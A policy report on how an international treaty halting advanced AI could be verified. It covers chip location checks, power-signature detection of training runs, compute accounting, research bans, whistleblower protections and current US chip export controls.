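Slow equipment and winding cables make a chip seem further away than it is, but never nearer. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is close, while a slow one proves very little. If someone moved a chip from Singapore to Beijing, roughly 4,500 kilometres, it could not answer a server in Singapore over fibre in less than about 45 milliseconds. (Radio signals in air travel about half as fast again as light in fibre, so a cautious inspector would allow for 1,500 kilometres in the first example rather than 1,000.)

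A circle with a radius of 1,000 kilometres covers about 3.1 million square kilometres, almost the area of India. Replies to several servers would narrow the area, but the method is much better for checking whether a chip has left a country than for finding which building it is in. This imprecision is partly an advantage, because a government may agree to reveal a chip's region but not its address.

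The check locates the secret key rather than the chip. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be elsewhere, and Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem. They think chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on the method. For existing chips, Scher and colleagues suggest adding location tracking through a firmware update, perhaps bundled with security patches that owners want. Owners could refuse the update, and a determined state could probably defeat the tracking. Scher and colleagues rate this kind of tracking as somewhat useful for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents and give it no role for larger ones.

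### What the chips are computing

Most AI chips in a known data centre will be doing something legal. The simplest way to learn what they are doing is to ask the operator for reports. Belfield suggests that auditors of the largest data centres could receive detailed but anonymised records of use. The auditors could also send a cryptographic puzzle to a randomly chosen chip. A late answer might mean the chip was busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor would learn nothing about the content of the work.

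Scher and Thiergart describe a stricter version called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of everything its chips do, inspectors check the register, and the operator then shows that the unaccounted chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. This is harder at larger sites. Running at half their rated speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 1.3×10^25 FLOP in 30 days. To prove that none of this was a training run above the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, the operator would have to account for about 92 per cent of the work. A site with 100,000 H100s would have to account for 99.94 per cent of its work over a year, and very few businesses keep such exact records of anything.

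Inspectors could test the register by rerunning a sample of the declared jobs. This would require a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They prefer a cruder method, which is to limit the connections between chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send text to users but too slow to join a larger training run. This method would not require access to anybody's code. It works poorly for limits as low as the MIRI draft's, because 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP on their own in about six months, though they would take about 50 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

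Inspectors would also want evidence that does not come from the operator. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to classify a chip's work from its power use if the operator was trying to deceive inspectors. Several experiments in 2026 suggest that it may be easier than they expected, at least in some conditions.

The most relevant study of whether AI training can be detected from power use is a simulation in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results, and start again, about once a second. Power use falls by around 30 per cent during each pause, so the whole building's power use rises and falls regularly. Inference doesn't produce this pattern, because users' requests arrive irregularly.

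The pulse's frequency drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so a test for one fixed frequency soon loses track of it. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. Their program cuts a five-minute power record into short overlapping slices, finds the frequencies that stand out in each, and looks for the strongest sequence of frequencies that changes only slowly from one slice to the next. They set the alarm threshold so that 1 per cent of simulated records without a large training run would trigger it, then tested the program on 200 records that contained one.

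| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Operator not hiding, little or moderate drift | Tracker detected every training run |
| Operator not hiding, extreme drift | Tracker detected 96 per cent |
| Simple fixed-frequency test, moderate drift | Detected 23 per cent |
| Operator using the strongest disguise tested, five-minute record | Tracker detected 27 per cent |
| The same disguise, watched for 24 hours | Tracker detected 87 per cent |

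The meter can be simple, but it has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. It could sit on the cable into the building, outside the operator's control. In a small trial with a real language model, the most effective way of hiding from the meter required 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result.

Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Apart from that trial and some measurements on a single chip, their evidence is synthetic, because companies do not publish power data for whole facilities. The tracker detects a regular rhythm in power use, and some legal computing has a similar rhythm, including large batches of inference that no user is waiting for. It would miss training in which the chips do not work in step, and equipment that smooths a building's power use could hide the rhythm. If a site may carry out small training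 runs, as the MIRI draft allows, it would be hard to distinguish a permitted run from a forbidden one by power use. Measuring total energy use would not solve this, because it puts only a loose limit on how much computing a dishonest operator has done.

Other researchers have measured real chips at much closer range. Kimpson and colleagues report that Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a fast current probe around a single chip's power cables and could tell training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the chip's own readings of power, memory and activity and reached 98.2 per cent, but only 43 to 87 per cent on the hardest workloads when the operator disguised them. The higher figures are encouraging for monitoring honest sites, but inspectors worry mainly about dishonest operators, who may disguise their work.

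### On-site inspection

An inspector inside a building can tell at once whether it is a data centre from the racks of servers and the cooling around them. Inspectors can count the chips, install cameras to make sure none are removed, and compare what they find with sales records and the operator's reports.

None of this needs new technology, which is the main reason Scher and Thiergart remain hopeful. They say the vast majority of the methods they reviewed would need years of research first, but that physical access "can often substitute" for the missing technology. For example, inspectors can check a chip's location in person if nobody can yet build a chip that reports it reliably. The MIRI draft likewise starts with inspectors permanently on site and later hands some of their work to automated checks.

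Koopmanschap and Barten point out that once chips are together in a monitored building, somebody can cut the power to all of them from a single point. A government that cannot tell whether a site is training a forbidden model can therefore still prevent it, though cutting the power would also stop the site's legal work.

An inspector can learn almost nothing about a program by looking at the chips running it, so inspectors would also need access to code or measurements. More access creates more opportunities to steal valuable secrets, which makes companies and governments reluctant to grant it. Inspectors can also visit only places that somebody has told them about or that another method has found.

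### AI screening and false alarms

An AI model could sift the data these methods produce, for example by comparing power records with sales records or flagging odd entries in a register of chip use. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors might have a company's own AI agents, or outside agents they trusted, search its data for possible violations, which people would then review. Scher and Thiergart imagine an AI that both sides trusted to examine secret material and report only whether it complied with the rules, though they say this depends on favourable developments in the technology.

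Hidden data centres are rare, so screening for them has the same false-alarm problem as screening a whole population for would-be bombers. If a model examines a million industrial sites, 10 of which are hidden data centres, and it catches 99 per cent of these but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it will flag about 10,000 innocent sites and about 10 hidden data centres.

- Real sites flagged: 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10
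- Innocent sites flagged: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one flagged site in a thousand would be a hidden data centre. A team inspecting one site every working day would need about 40 years to visit every flagged site, and almost everyone it visited would have done nothing wrong.

An alarm should therefore lead to a second remote check before anyone visits the site. If that check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first check's, about 100 innocent sites and nearly all of the 10 real ones would still be flagged. The same team could visit those in under six months. A third such check would leave about one innocent site.

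It is difficult to make the checks independent. A cold store might look suspicious in both a photograph and the electricity records because of its large chillers. Sales records would make a better second check, because a building can resemble a data centre without anyone having bought AI chips for it. Repeated checks also do not help to find sites that the first one missed. The 99 per cent in this example is optimistic for small sites, given that Clymer's classifier caught none of the four below 10 megawatts.

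Continuous monitoring multiplies false alarms. A meter with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate for every five-minute record would raise about three false alarms a day at each innocent data centre. To reduce them, Kimpson and colleagues add up the evidence over a long period and raise an alarm only when the total becomes very unlikely for an innocent site. In their simulation, 3 of 2,000 innocent sites triggered an alarm in a day. Real sites would behave less predictably than simulated ones, so inspectors would have to reset the threshold using records from each building.

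### Six layers of verification

Each method fails in some cases, so most designs combine several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent "layers", each of which could check compliance by itself if fully developed. The working paper covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so the layers may not catch the much smaller clusters in the MIRI draft.

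| Layer | What it would use | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Secure logs of the chip's own activity | Governments may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power and other physical measurements, compared with declared work | Needs new methods of analysis and a secure place to carry it out |
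| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Answers from staff, and inconsistencies between them | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Human sources, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Satellite images are not one of the layers. Baker and colleagues treat them as a less robust supplement, useful mainly for supporting the rest.

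Using several layers makes a violation harder to hide. Suppose each of the six had an even chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently. A violator would escape all of them about 1.6 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent if only three were working. Real layers would share some weaknesses. For example, the network taps and the sensors both depend on secure computers that rival governments trust, and a small, loyal staff would weaken all the methods that rely on people talking.

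For now, verifiers could rely on closer to three layers than six. Baker and colleagues say that the layers based on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. They expect that violators could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress, and they call for pilot schemes and for teams that try to break each system. The power-meter simulation, which Baker co-wrote, is a step in that direction, but it is still far from a device that Chinese and American engineers have both taken apart and approved.

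### What works at each size, and how quickly

Enforcing the MIRI draft would require finding much smaller clusters than Baker and colleagues consider. The draft's Appendix D rates each detection method by cluster size, separately for a government searching its own territory and for foreign governments checking that the search was honest. The table gives sizes in H100-equivalents.

| Method | Government searching at home | Foreign governments checking |
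|---|---|---|
| Compulsory declarations | Very useful down to 16 | Very useful down to 16 |
| Chip sales records | Very useful down to 1,000, somewhat useful down to 16 | Very useful down to 16 |
| Inspections | Very useful down to 100, somewhat useful at 16 | Very useful down to 100, somewhat useful at 16 |
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful down to 10,000, somewhat useful at 1,000 | Very useful down to 10,000, somewhat useful at 1,000 |
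| Electricity data | Somewhat useful down to 10,000 | Very useful down to 10,000 |
| Watching the black market | Somewhat useful at 1,000, very useful at 100 and 16 | Very useful from 10,000 down to 16 |
| Paying owners to sell or store their chips | Somewhat useful at 1,000, very useful at 100 and 16 | Somewhat useful down to 16 |

No method is of any use for detecting a single H100, and the draft has no provision for registering one. The ratings are judgements rather than test results, and some look optimistic. Declarations are very useful against a careless owner, but a government hiding a cluster would leave it out of its declaration.

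The timetable starts with the largest clusters because they are the easiest to find and could complete a forbidden run the fastest. Most of the world's AI chips are also in relatively few of them. Appendix D assumes that chips run at their full rated speed, so the times below would double at half speed.

| Clusters above | Deadline for monitoring | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP (limit for any training run) | Time to reach 10^23 FLOP (limit for further training of an existing model) |
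|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | 3 hours |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | 12 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | 73 days |

Under the draft treaty, governments would be expected to have been tracking every cluster of more than 1,000 chips before the treaty took effect. On day 1, officials and foreign inspectors would go to the big data centres to stop anyone from removing chips, with aircraft watching overhead. Most of these sites could keep operating. By day 10, investigators would be checking sales records and visiting places with unusually high power use. By day 100, owners would be moving clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips into secure buildings, and foreign inspectors would accompany the major transfers. The last stage would deal with clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

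Each deadline falls just before a cluster of that size could finish a training run at the draft's main limit. The deadlines come much too late for further training of an existing model. A cluster of 100 H100s could reach the limit for such training about eight times before day 100. Further training may matter more, because anyone can download a capable open model.

A cluster of 1,000 H100s would be hard to detect by satellite, yet at half speed it could perform about 1.6×10^25 FLOP in a year, roughly four times what DeepSeek-R1 took to train. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner is actively hiding it. Even 10,000 could do nearly a third of Grok 4's training in a year. They conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the limit on computing falls. New chips are easier to control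 because few factories make them, and chips in a monitored building can always be switched off. Under a limit as low as the MIRI draft's, inspectors looking for chips that are already hidden would rely less on satellites than on old sales records and people who know where the chips went.

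## Monitoring researchers, research and small computers

Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a dangerous model, so a body that began by monitoring large data centres would have to track smaller and smaller clusters or stop people from improving the algorithms.

### How quickly the clusters could shrink

Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10,000 H100-equivalents today, about the size below which satellite images stop being useful. The MIRI draft allows clusters of up to 16 outside monitored buildings. Since 10,000 is 625 times 16, the same training would fit on one of those clusters once methods were 625 times as efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, then:

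years needed = ln 625 ÷ ln r

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | From 10,000 chips to 16 | From 16 chips to one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.9 years | 2.5 years |
| 6 times | 3.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 16 times | 2.3 years | 1 year |

The lowest rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023. Its central estimate is that the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, or falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which MIRI rounds to three. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the reduction from 10,000 chips to 16 could take from 3.5 to 11 years. The estimate leaves out everything developers do to a model after pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns from a large amount of text.

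The middle rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). AI tests become too easy within months or years, so old and new models often have no test scores in common. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores to place 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, which let them compare the compute behind models of similar ability. They treat ability as one number, although Anthropic's models, for example, did better on a coding test than the scale predicted and worse on one that used images. All such estimates are uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

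MIRI published the highest rate in December 2025, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level of ability, the analysis fits a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls by a median of 16 times a year, or about 60 times by a weighted average, but the results for single levels run from about two to 30,000, so neither figure deserves much confidence. The post forecast a fall of 20 times for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from two to 200. In the discussion below the post, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, one of Ho's co-authors, argued that the method exaggerates progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, but he agreed that three times a year is too low for this kind of catching up.

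Catching up is easier than going first, because a latecomer can copy published methods or train on a larger model's outputs. A secret group with 16 chips could use those shortcuts to approach the best existing models, but not to go far beyond them. The ban is mainly meant to prevent anyone from going beyond them. The 2.3-year figure is therefore more believable for the spread of existing abilities than for a first superintelligence.

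Algorithmic progress may also help small clusters less than large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the period's main inventions. Even after adding other inventions from the literature, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale. Most of the remainder seems to come from changes that bring larger gains as training grows, above all the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over an older design rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they set a more demanding performance target.

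This is evidence against the simple calculation, but it is weaker for the clusters that matter here, because the largest model in those experiments had 29 million parameters. At half speed, 16 H100s could perform about 2.5×10^23 FLOP in a year, close to what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Even a cluster that counts as small under the MIRI draft could therefore train far larger models than any Gundlach and colleagues tested.

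### Why MIRI would restrict research

Scher and colleagues argue that if the trend continued, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. They are unsure whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and say that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable" either way. They conclude that governments must instead stop the research that would make those computers dangerous.

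They give two further reasons. The first is that progress sometimes comes in jumps, and inspectors might get little warning of the next one. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the usual rate. The second is that a different approach to AI might need far less compute from the start.

An imperfect research ban could still be useful. If it slowed the yearly gain from a factor of three to a factor of 1.2, getting from 10,000 chips to 16 would take about 35 years instead of six. The cap on training would help too, because researchers could no longer test their ideas on large models, and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that some advances show their value only at scale. But a ban that halved the yearly gain, to a factor of 1.5, would add only about ten years, and MIRI wants a halt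 that could last decades.

### What the ban would cover

Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the treaty harder to verify. The restricted research includes better methods for training general-purpose models, methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, and improvements to AI chips and their manufacture. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal.

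A Research Controls division within the Coalition Technical Body would sort restricted research into two classes. Governments would monitor "controlled" research and let the division review it. They would have to prevent "prohibited" research, and could not help anyone abroad do it through funding, hosting, teaching or publishing. The division could change the boundary between the classes, and researchers could ask it for a ruling.

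Drawing that boundary would be difficult. A hospital's researchers might find a way to train a diagnostic model with a tenth of the data, and the same method might work for a general-purpose model. Gundlach and colleagues measured which inventions save compute, and their results are useful both for designing a treaty and for evading one. Epoch AI suggests that most recent gains might come from better data instead of cleverer algorithms. If so, the authorities would also have to supervise people who write, select and clean training text, and much of that work looks like ordinary publishing or office work.

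### Who would be watched, and how

Scher and colleagues think the ban is enforceable because few people have the necessary skills. Their estimates of how many people do depend on the level of skill required. The last column below assumes officials interview everyone in the group once a year, over 250 working days.

| Group | Estimated number | Interviews per working day |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI | Hundreds | Up to 4 |
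| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | 20 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 | 280 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million | 4,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Up to tens of millions | 40,000 for every 10 million |

These numbers are rough. Scher and colleagues reached 5,000 by adding up the 2,708 contributors listed for six well-known models and allowing for companies that publish no such list. The last row draws on figures such as the 8 million users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Governments could plausibly keep track of the top two groups, but tracking the bottom one would require the kind of mass surveillance that MIRI says it wants to avoid.

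Under Article IX, each country would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explain the rules to them and punish violations. The agency would also give people a secure way to report a forbidden discovery that they had made by accident. International checks could include:

- interviews by American and Chinese officials, perhaps with someone from the researcher's own government present
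- tracking the jobs of people who used to do restricted research or who work close to it
- American and Chinese auditors stationed inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories

The notes to the draft say that penalties "may need to be severe". They cite the fines and prison terms in the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and suggest that governments could consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They also describe a gentler precedent, the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which helped former Soviet weapons scientists find peaceful work so that they would have less reason to sell their knowledge. A similar program would probably be worth funding, since the treaty would put thousands of well-paid specialists out of a job.

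Officials from a rival power could use the interviews to recruit an informant or learn a trade secret, so the home government has good reason to send an observer. But a researcher who knows about a secret government project is unlikely to mention it in front of that observer. Interviews would work better against a company that was hiding something from its own government.

Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary hardware might escape notice while working on a new approach to AI. This gap is serious because the possibility of someone finding such an approach is one of their reasons for banning research. A ban would still slow the group down by depriving it of money, recruits and other people's published results. It would do less to slow an AI that did research on its own. In August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously able to contribute much to research.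 Once models can contribute more, a research ban would have to cover running them as well as training them.

### Whistleblowers and asylum

A project stays secret only if everyone who knows about it keeps quiet. If each member of a team had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a team of 200 would have an 87 per cent chance of being exposed within the year, and a team of ten would have a 10 per cent chance. Whistleblowing is therefore a strong check on large projects, which satellites can often find anyway, but a weaker one on small projects.

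Article X is meant to make reporting safer. It would protect anyone who in good faith gives credible evidence of a violation, including contractors, suppliers and public officials, along with their family members and close associates. Governments could not dismiss, prosecute, threaten or imprison these people, or let others retaliate against them. Confidentiality agreements would not bind them, and they could report anonymously. Member states would also offer them and their families asylum, travel documents and a secure route out.

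Asylum is the most important of these promises, because a government hiding a violation is unlikely to protect the person who exposes it. The United States has made similar offers before. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Scher and colleagues think the 1951 Refugee Convention might need an amendment or a supplementary agreement to cover AI whistleblowers. They leave out cash rewards, which might bring in more reports but could look like paying citizens to betray their country.

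Rewards would also tempt people to invent violations. The draft protects only those who report credible information in good faith, but somebody has to judge whether a report meets those conditions, and an engineer offered the chance to move abroad with the whole family has an obvious motive to exaggerate.

### Travel limits on AI staff in China

Asylum only helps people who can leave, and China has begun to restrict foreign travel by its leading AI specialists. Founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to go abroad, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a May 2026 Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. China had long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists, prominent academics and the heads of state companies. Officials now choose people for their importance to the country as well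 as their rank or employer.

By late September the authorities had extended the rule to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the Chinese industry ministry did not answer questions about either, so nobody outside the government knows how many people are on the list. The exit bans that took effect on 15 September are public. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that they cover people whom the authorities consider a danger to "industrial or technological security".

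China is doing this to keep valuable knowledge at home, not to stop dangerous research, and the people on the list may go on building better models. Still, the policy is the closest current example of the tracking in Article IX, and it suggests that a determined state can list its key AI researchers and control where they go. It would also undermine Article X, because an engineer whose children cannot leave the country is much less likely to expose a secret project, even if another government offers a visa.

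Many Chinese founders still move to Singapore despite the controls, and some set up there before they have built anything the authorities might want to keep, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*. A research ban that targeted only prominent researchers would face the same problem, because ambitious researchers could leave before they were prominent enough to be put on a list.

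China's proposed export controls are more lenient toward published work than the MIRI draft, which would ban the publication of new prohibited research anywhere in the coalition. The proposed control list covers the weights and source code of China's most advanced models but exempts open-source technology and research already in the public domain, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

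### Is research protected speech?

In the United States, the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, would be an obstacle to a ban on publishing or teaching research. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are government orders that block publication in advance. A treaty would not remove that obstacle. In Reid v. Covert (1957), the leading opinion in the Supreme Court said that no international agreement can free the government from constitutional limits.

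The main precedent for the MIRI draft is the rule that nuclear information is "born secret". The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted all data on making atomic weapons and on producing fissionable material, unless officials decided to release it. The rule applies even to private citizens who work something out for themselves without ever seeing a classified document. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled whether this is constitutional.

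United States v. The Progressive (1979) came closest to settling whether the US government can block the publication of dangerous technical information. The Progressive, a small magazine, planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, which the journalist Howard Morland had put together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge, Robert Warren, stopped publication. He reasoned that mistakenly ruling for the magazine could lead to thermonuclear annihilation, which would make the right to publish moot. About six months later a newspaper printed similar information, the government dropped the case, and The Progressive ran the article.

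Supporters of a research ban can cite this case, since the judge accepted that the scale of a possible catastrophe could outweigh free speech. But the injunction lasted half a year, and it failed because other people could work out the same secret. AI research has been far more open than bomb design ever was, and thousands of people know the published methods well enough to improve on them.

Bernstein v. Department of Justice is closer to AI because it concerned software. In the 1990s American export rules treated strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it, and officials told him he needed a licence. In 1999 two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel held that source code of this kind is protected speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, partly because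 it gave officials too much discretion. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. The case therefore did not settle that code is speech, although people often cite it as if it had.

Article VIII would face the same complaint about discretion, because officials could redefine prohibited research as they went along. A narrower law would have a better chance in court. Congress could probably forbid large training runs, which are conduct more than speech, and could stop funding restricted research. It would have much more trouble punishing a professor for explaining a new training method to a class. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with funding and publication, and funding is the much safer of the two legally.

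Scientists might also agree to limits without a law. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists adopted voluntary guidelines on recombinant DNA that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments. But they were mostly academics who could delay their work. AI companies have investors and competitors, so they would find it much harder to keep to voluntary limits.

### Chilling effects

Surveillance can deter people from legal activities, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Jonathon Penney measured one in *Chilling Effects* (2016), using Edward Snowden's June 2013 disclosures about American mass surveillance as a natural experiment. He tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles over 32 months spanning the disclosures. The articles were legal to read but covered subjects linked to terrorism, such as car bombs. Views fell by nearly 30 per cent afterwards. Interest in terrorism also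 rises and falls with events, so surveillance may not explain the whole drop.

Evidence about scientists comes from the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that investigated researchers for undisclosed ties to China between 2018 and 2022. For *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities. About 72 per cent said they did not feel safe as researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45 per cent now avoided applying for them. Frightened people may have been more likely to answer, and those who had thought about leaving did not necessarily go. The programme also disproportionately affected one ethnic group, so a system that treated all AI researchers alike might cause less fear, or might frighten more people.

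Deterring restricted research is the aim, and Scher and colleagues hope that most researchers will give it up once it becomes illegal and disreputable. Deterrence does harm when people also abandon permitted work that looks similar, and safety research is particularly at risk. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, came partly from researchers who wanted AI to do what people intend. It also helped make chatbots successful products. Under Article VIII, a safety researcher with a similar idea could not easily tell whether it was encouraged, controlled or criminal.

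The draft lets researchers ask for a ruling, which would help if the answer came within days and protected anyone who relied on it, but it sets no deadline and promises no such protection. Faced with severe penalties and months of waiting, a cautious researcher would probably choose another subject, even though a halt is supposed to give safety research time to catch up.

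## How governments and companies already police rivals' AI

The United States already tracks some AI chips abroad, restricts who can rent them and prosecutes smugglers, all without China's agreement. AI companies also search their customers' activity for signs that a rival is copying their models. These measures are the main current example of monitoring people who never consented to it, though none of them limits how powerful an AI anyone may build.

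The American measures rest mostly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends certain goods abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. Its rules still apply when a chip is resold, even if the buyer and seller are both foreign. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that exporters also need a licence to supply advanced chips to subsidiaries of Chinese companies anywhere in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

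### Hidden trackers and smuggling cases

In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips. Its two main sources said that agents placed them only in shipments already under investigation (The Nation Thailand, *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, 2025). Five other people, who worked in the supply chain, knew of trackers in servers from Dell and Super Micro, usually hidden in the packaging (Reuters report, copied in BusinessDay). Reuters could not find out how often agents had used trackers on chips. The government had not officially confirmed the practice (The Decoder, *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers*).

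American investigators have used trackers for decades on other controlled goods, such as aircraft parts. A tracker records where a crate goes, which can help prosecutors show that a buyer in Malaysia was a front for one in China. But a tracker in the packaging becomes useless once somebody unpacks the server, and it doesn't record what the chips compute. Of all the surveillance used against rival AI developers, tracking probably intrudes least on innocent people, because it covers few shipments and agents need a reason to choose them.

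The Justice Department has charged four people with illegally exporting Nvidia chips to China, according to LexisNexis' *Alleged AI chip smuggling to China leads to U.S. calls*. Prosecutors alleged the group shipped about 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, through Malaysia and Thailand. Anyone who deliberately breaks the export rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation.

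If the MIRI team's estimate of 100,000 to a million smuggled H100s is right, cases of this size account for only a small part of the trade. Nvidia disputes that smuggling is this extensive. In October 2026 it told MIT Technology Review that the authorities and the press had found only a negligible amount of diversion compared with the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). However, the diversion found so far is only a minimum, and investigators have had no routine way to look for the rest.

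### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a location or inventory check for advanced AI chips sent abroad, rather than track only a few suspicious shipments. Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

The bill gained momentum from a scandal at Nvidia. In October, The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former executive at the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, is under criminal investigation in the United States over suspected smuggling to China, but says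 it obeys the export rules. The Chinese foreign ministry called the spying allegations unfounded (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

Eastland, citing unnamed sources, reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairman had agreed in early December to put the bill into the annual defence act. The sources said the bill had changed little in the final negotiations. Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century, so the bill will probably become law.

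Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, gives the most detailed picture of how the scheme would work. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, offered this version of the bill in June. The Commerce Department would have 210 days to study possible methods and report to Congress, 270 days to propose rules and a year to put them into force. It could accept several kinds of check:

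- regular inspections or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be
- regular statements from a trusted company that it still controls all its chips
- location checks in which the chip answers a timed signal from a trusted server

The department could also keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, and require anyone involved in designing, making, selling, transporting or guarding the chips to supply the information. The record would amount to a chip registry like the one the MIRI draft requires, except that it would cover only chips outside the United States and only the American government would control it.

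In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected that the requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who co-sponsored the bill, claims that Nvidia representatives told him in private "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, Nvidia did not confirm his account, and Foster has an obvious interest in saying so. Still, Nvidia had already introduced software with some of these features when the association objected.

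Cost may be a smaller obstacle than the industry suggests. Infobae reported that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, concluded in September that timed signals would be the cheapest option. MIT Technology Review also considers them the hardest to evade. Signed statements from companies are much weaker evidence, because smugglers can sign false ones.

### The dispute over Nvidia backdoors

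China objected to chip tracking before the United States had required any. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted chips to report their location, and said that American experts considered Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature. Its announcement gave no technical evidence of a backdoor.

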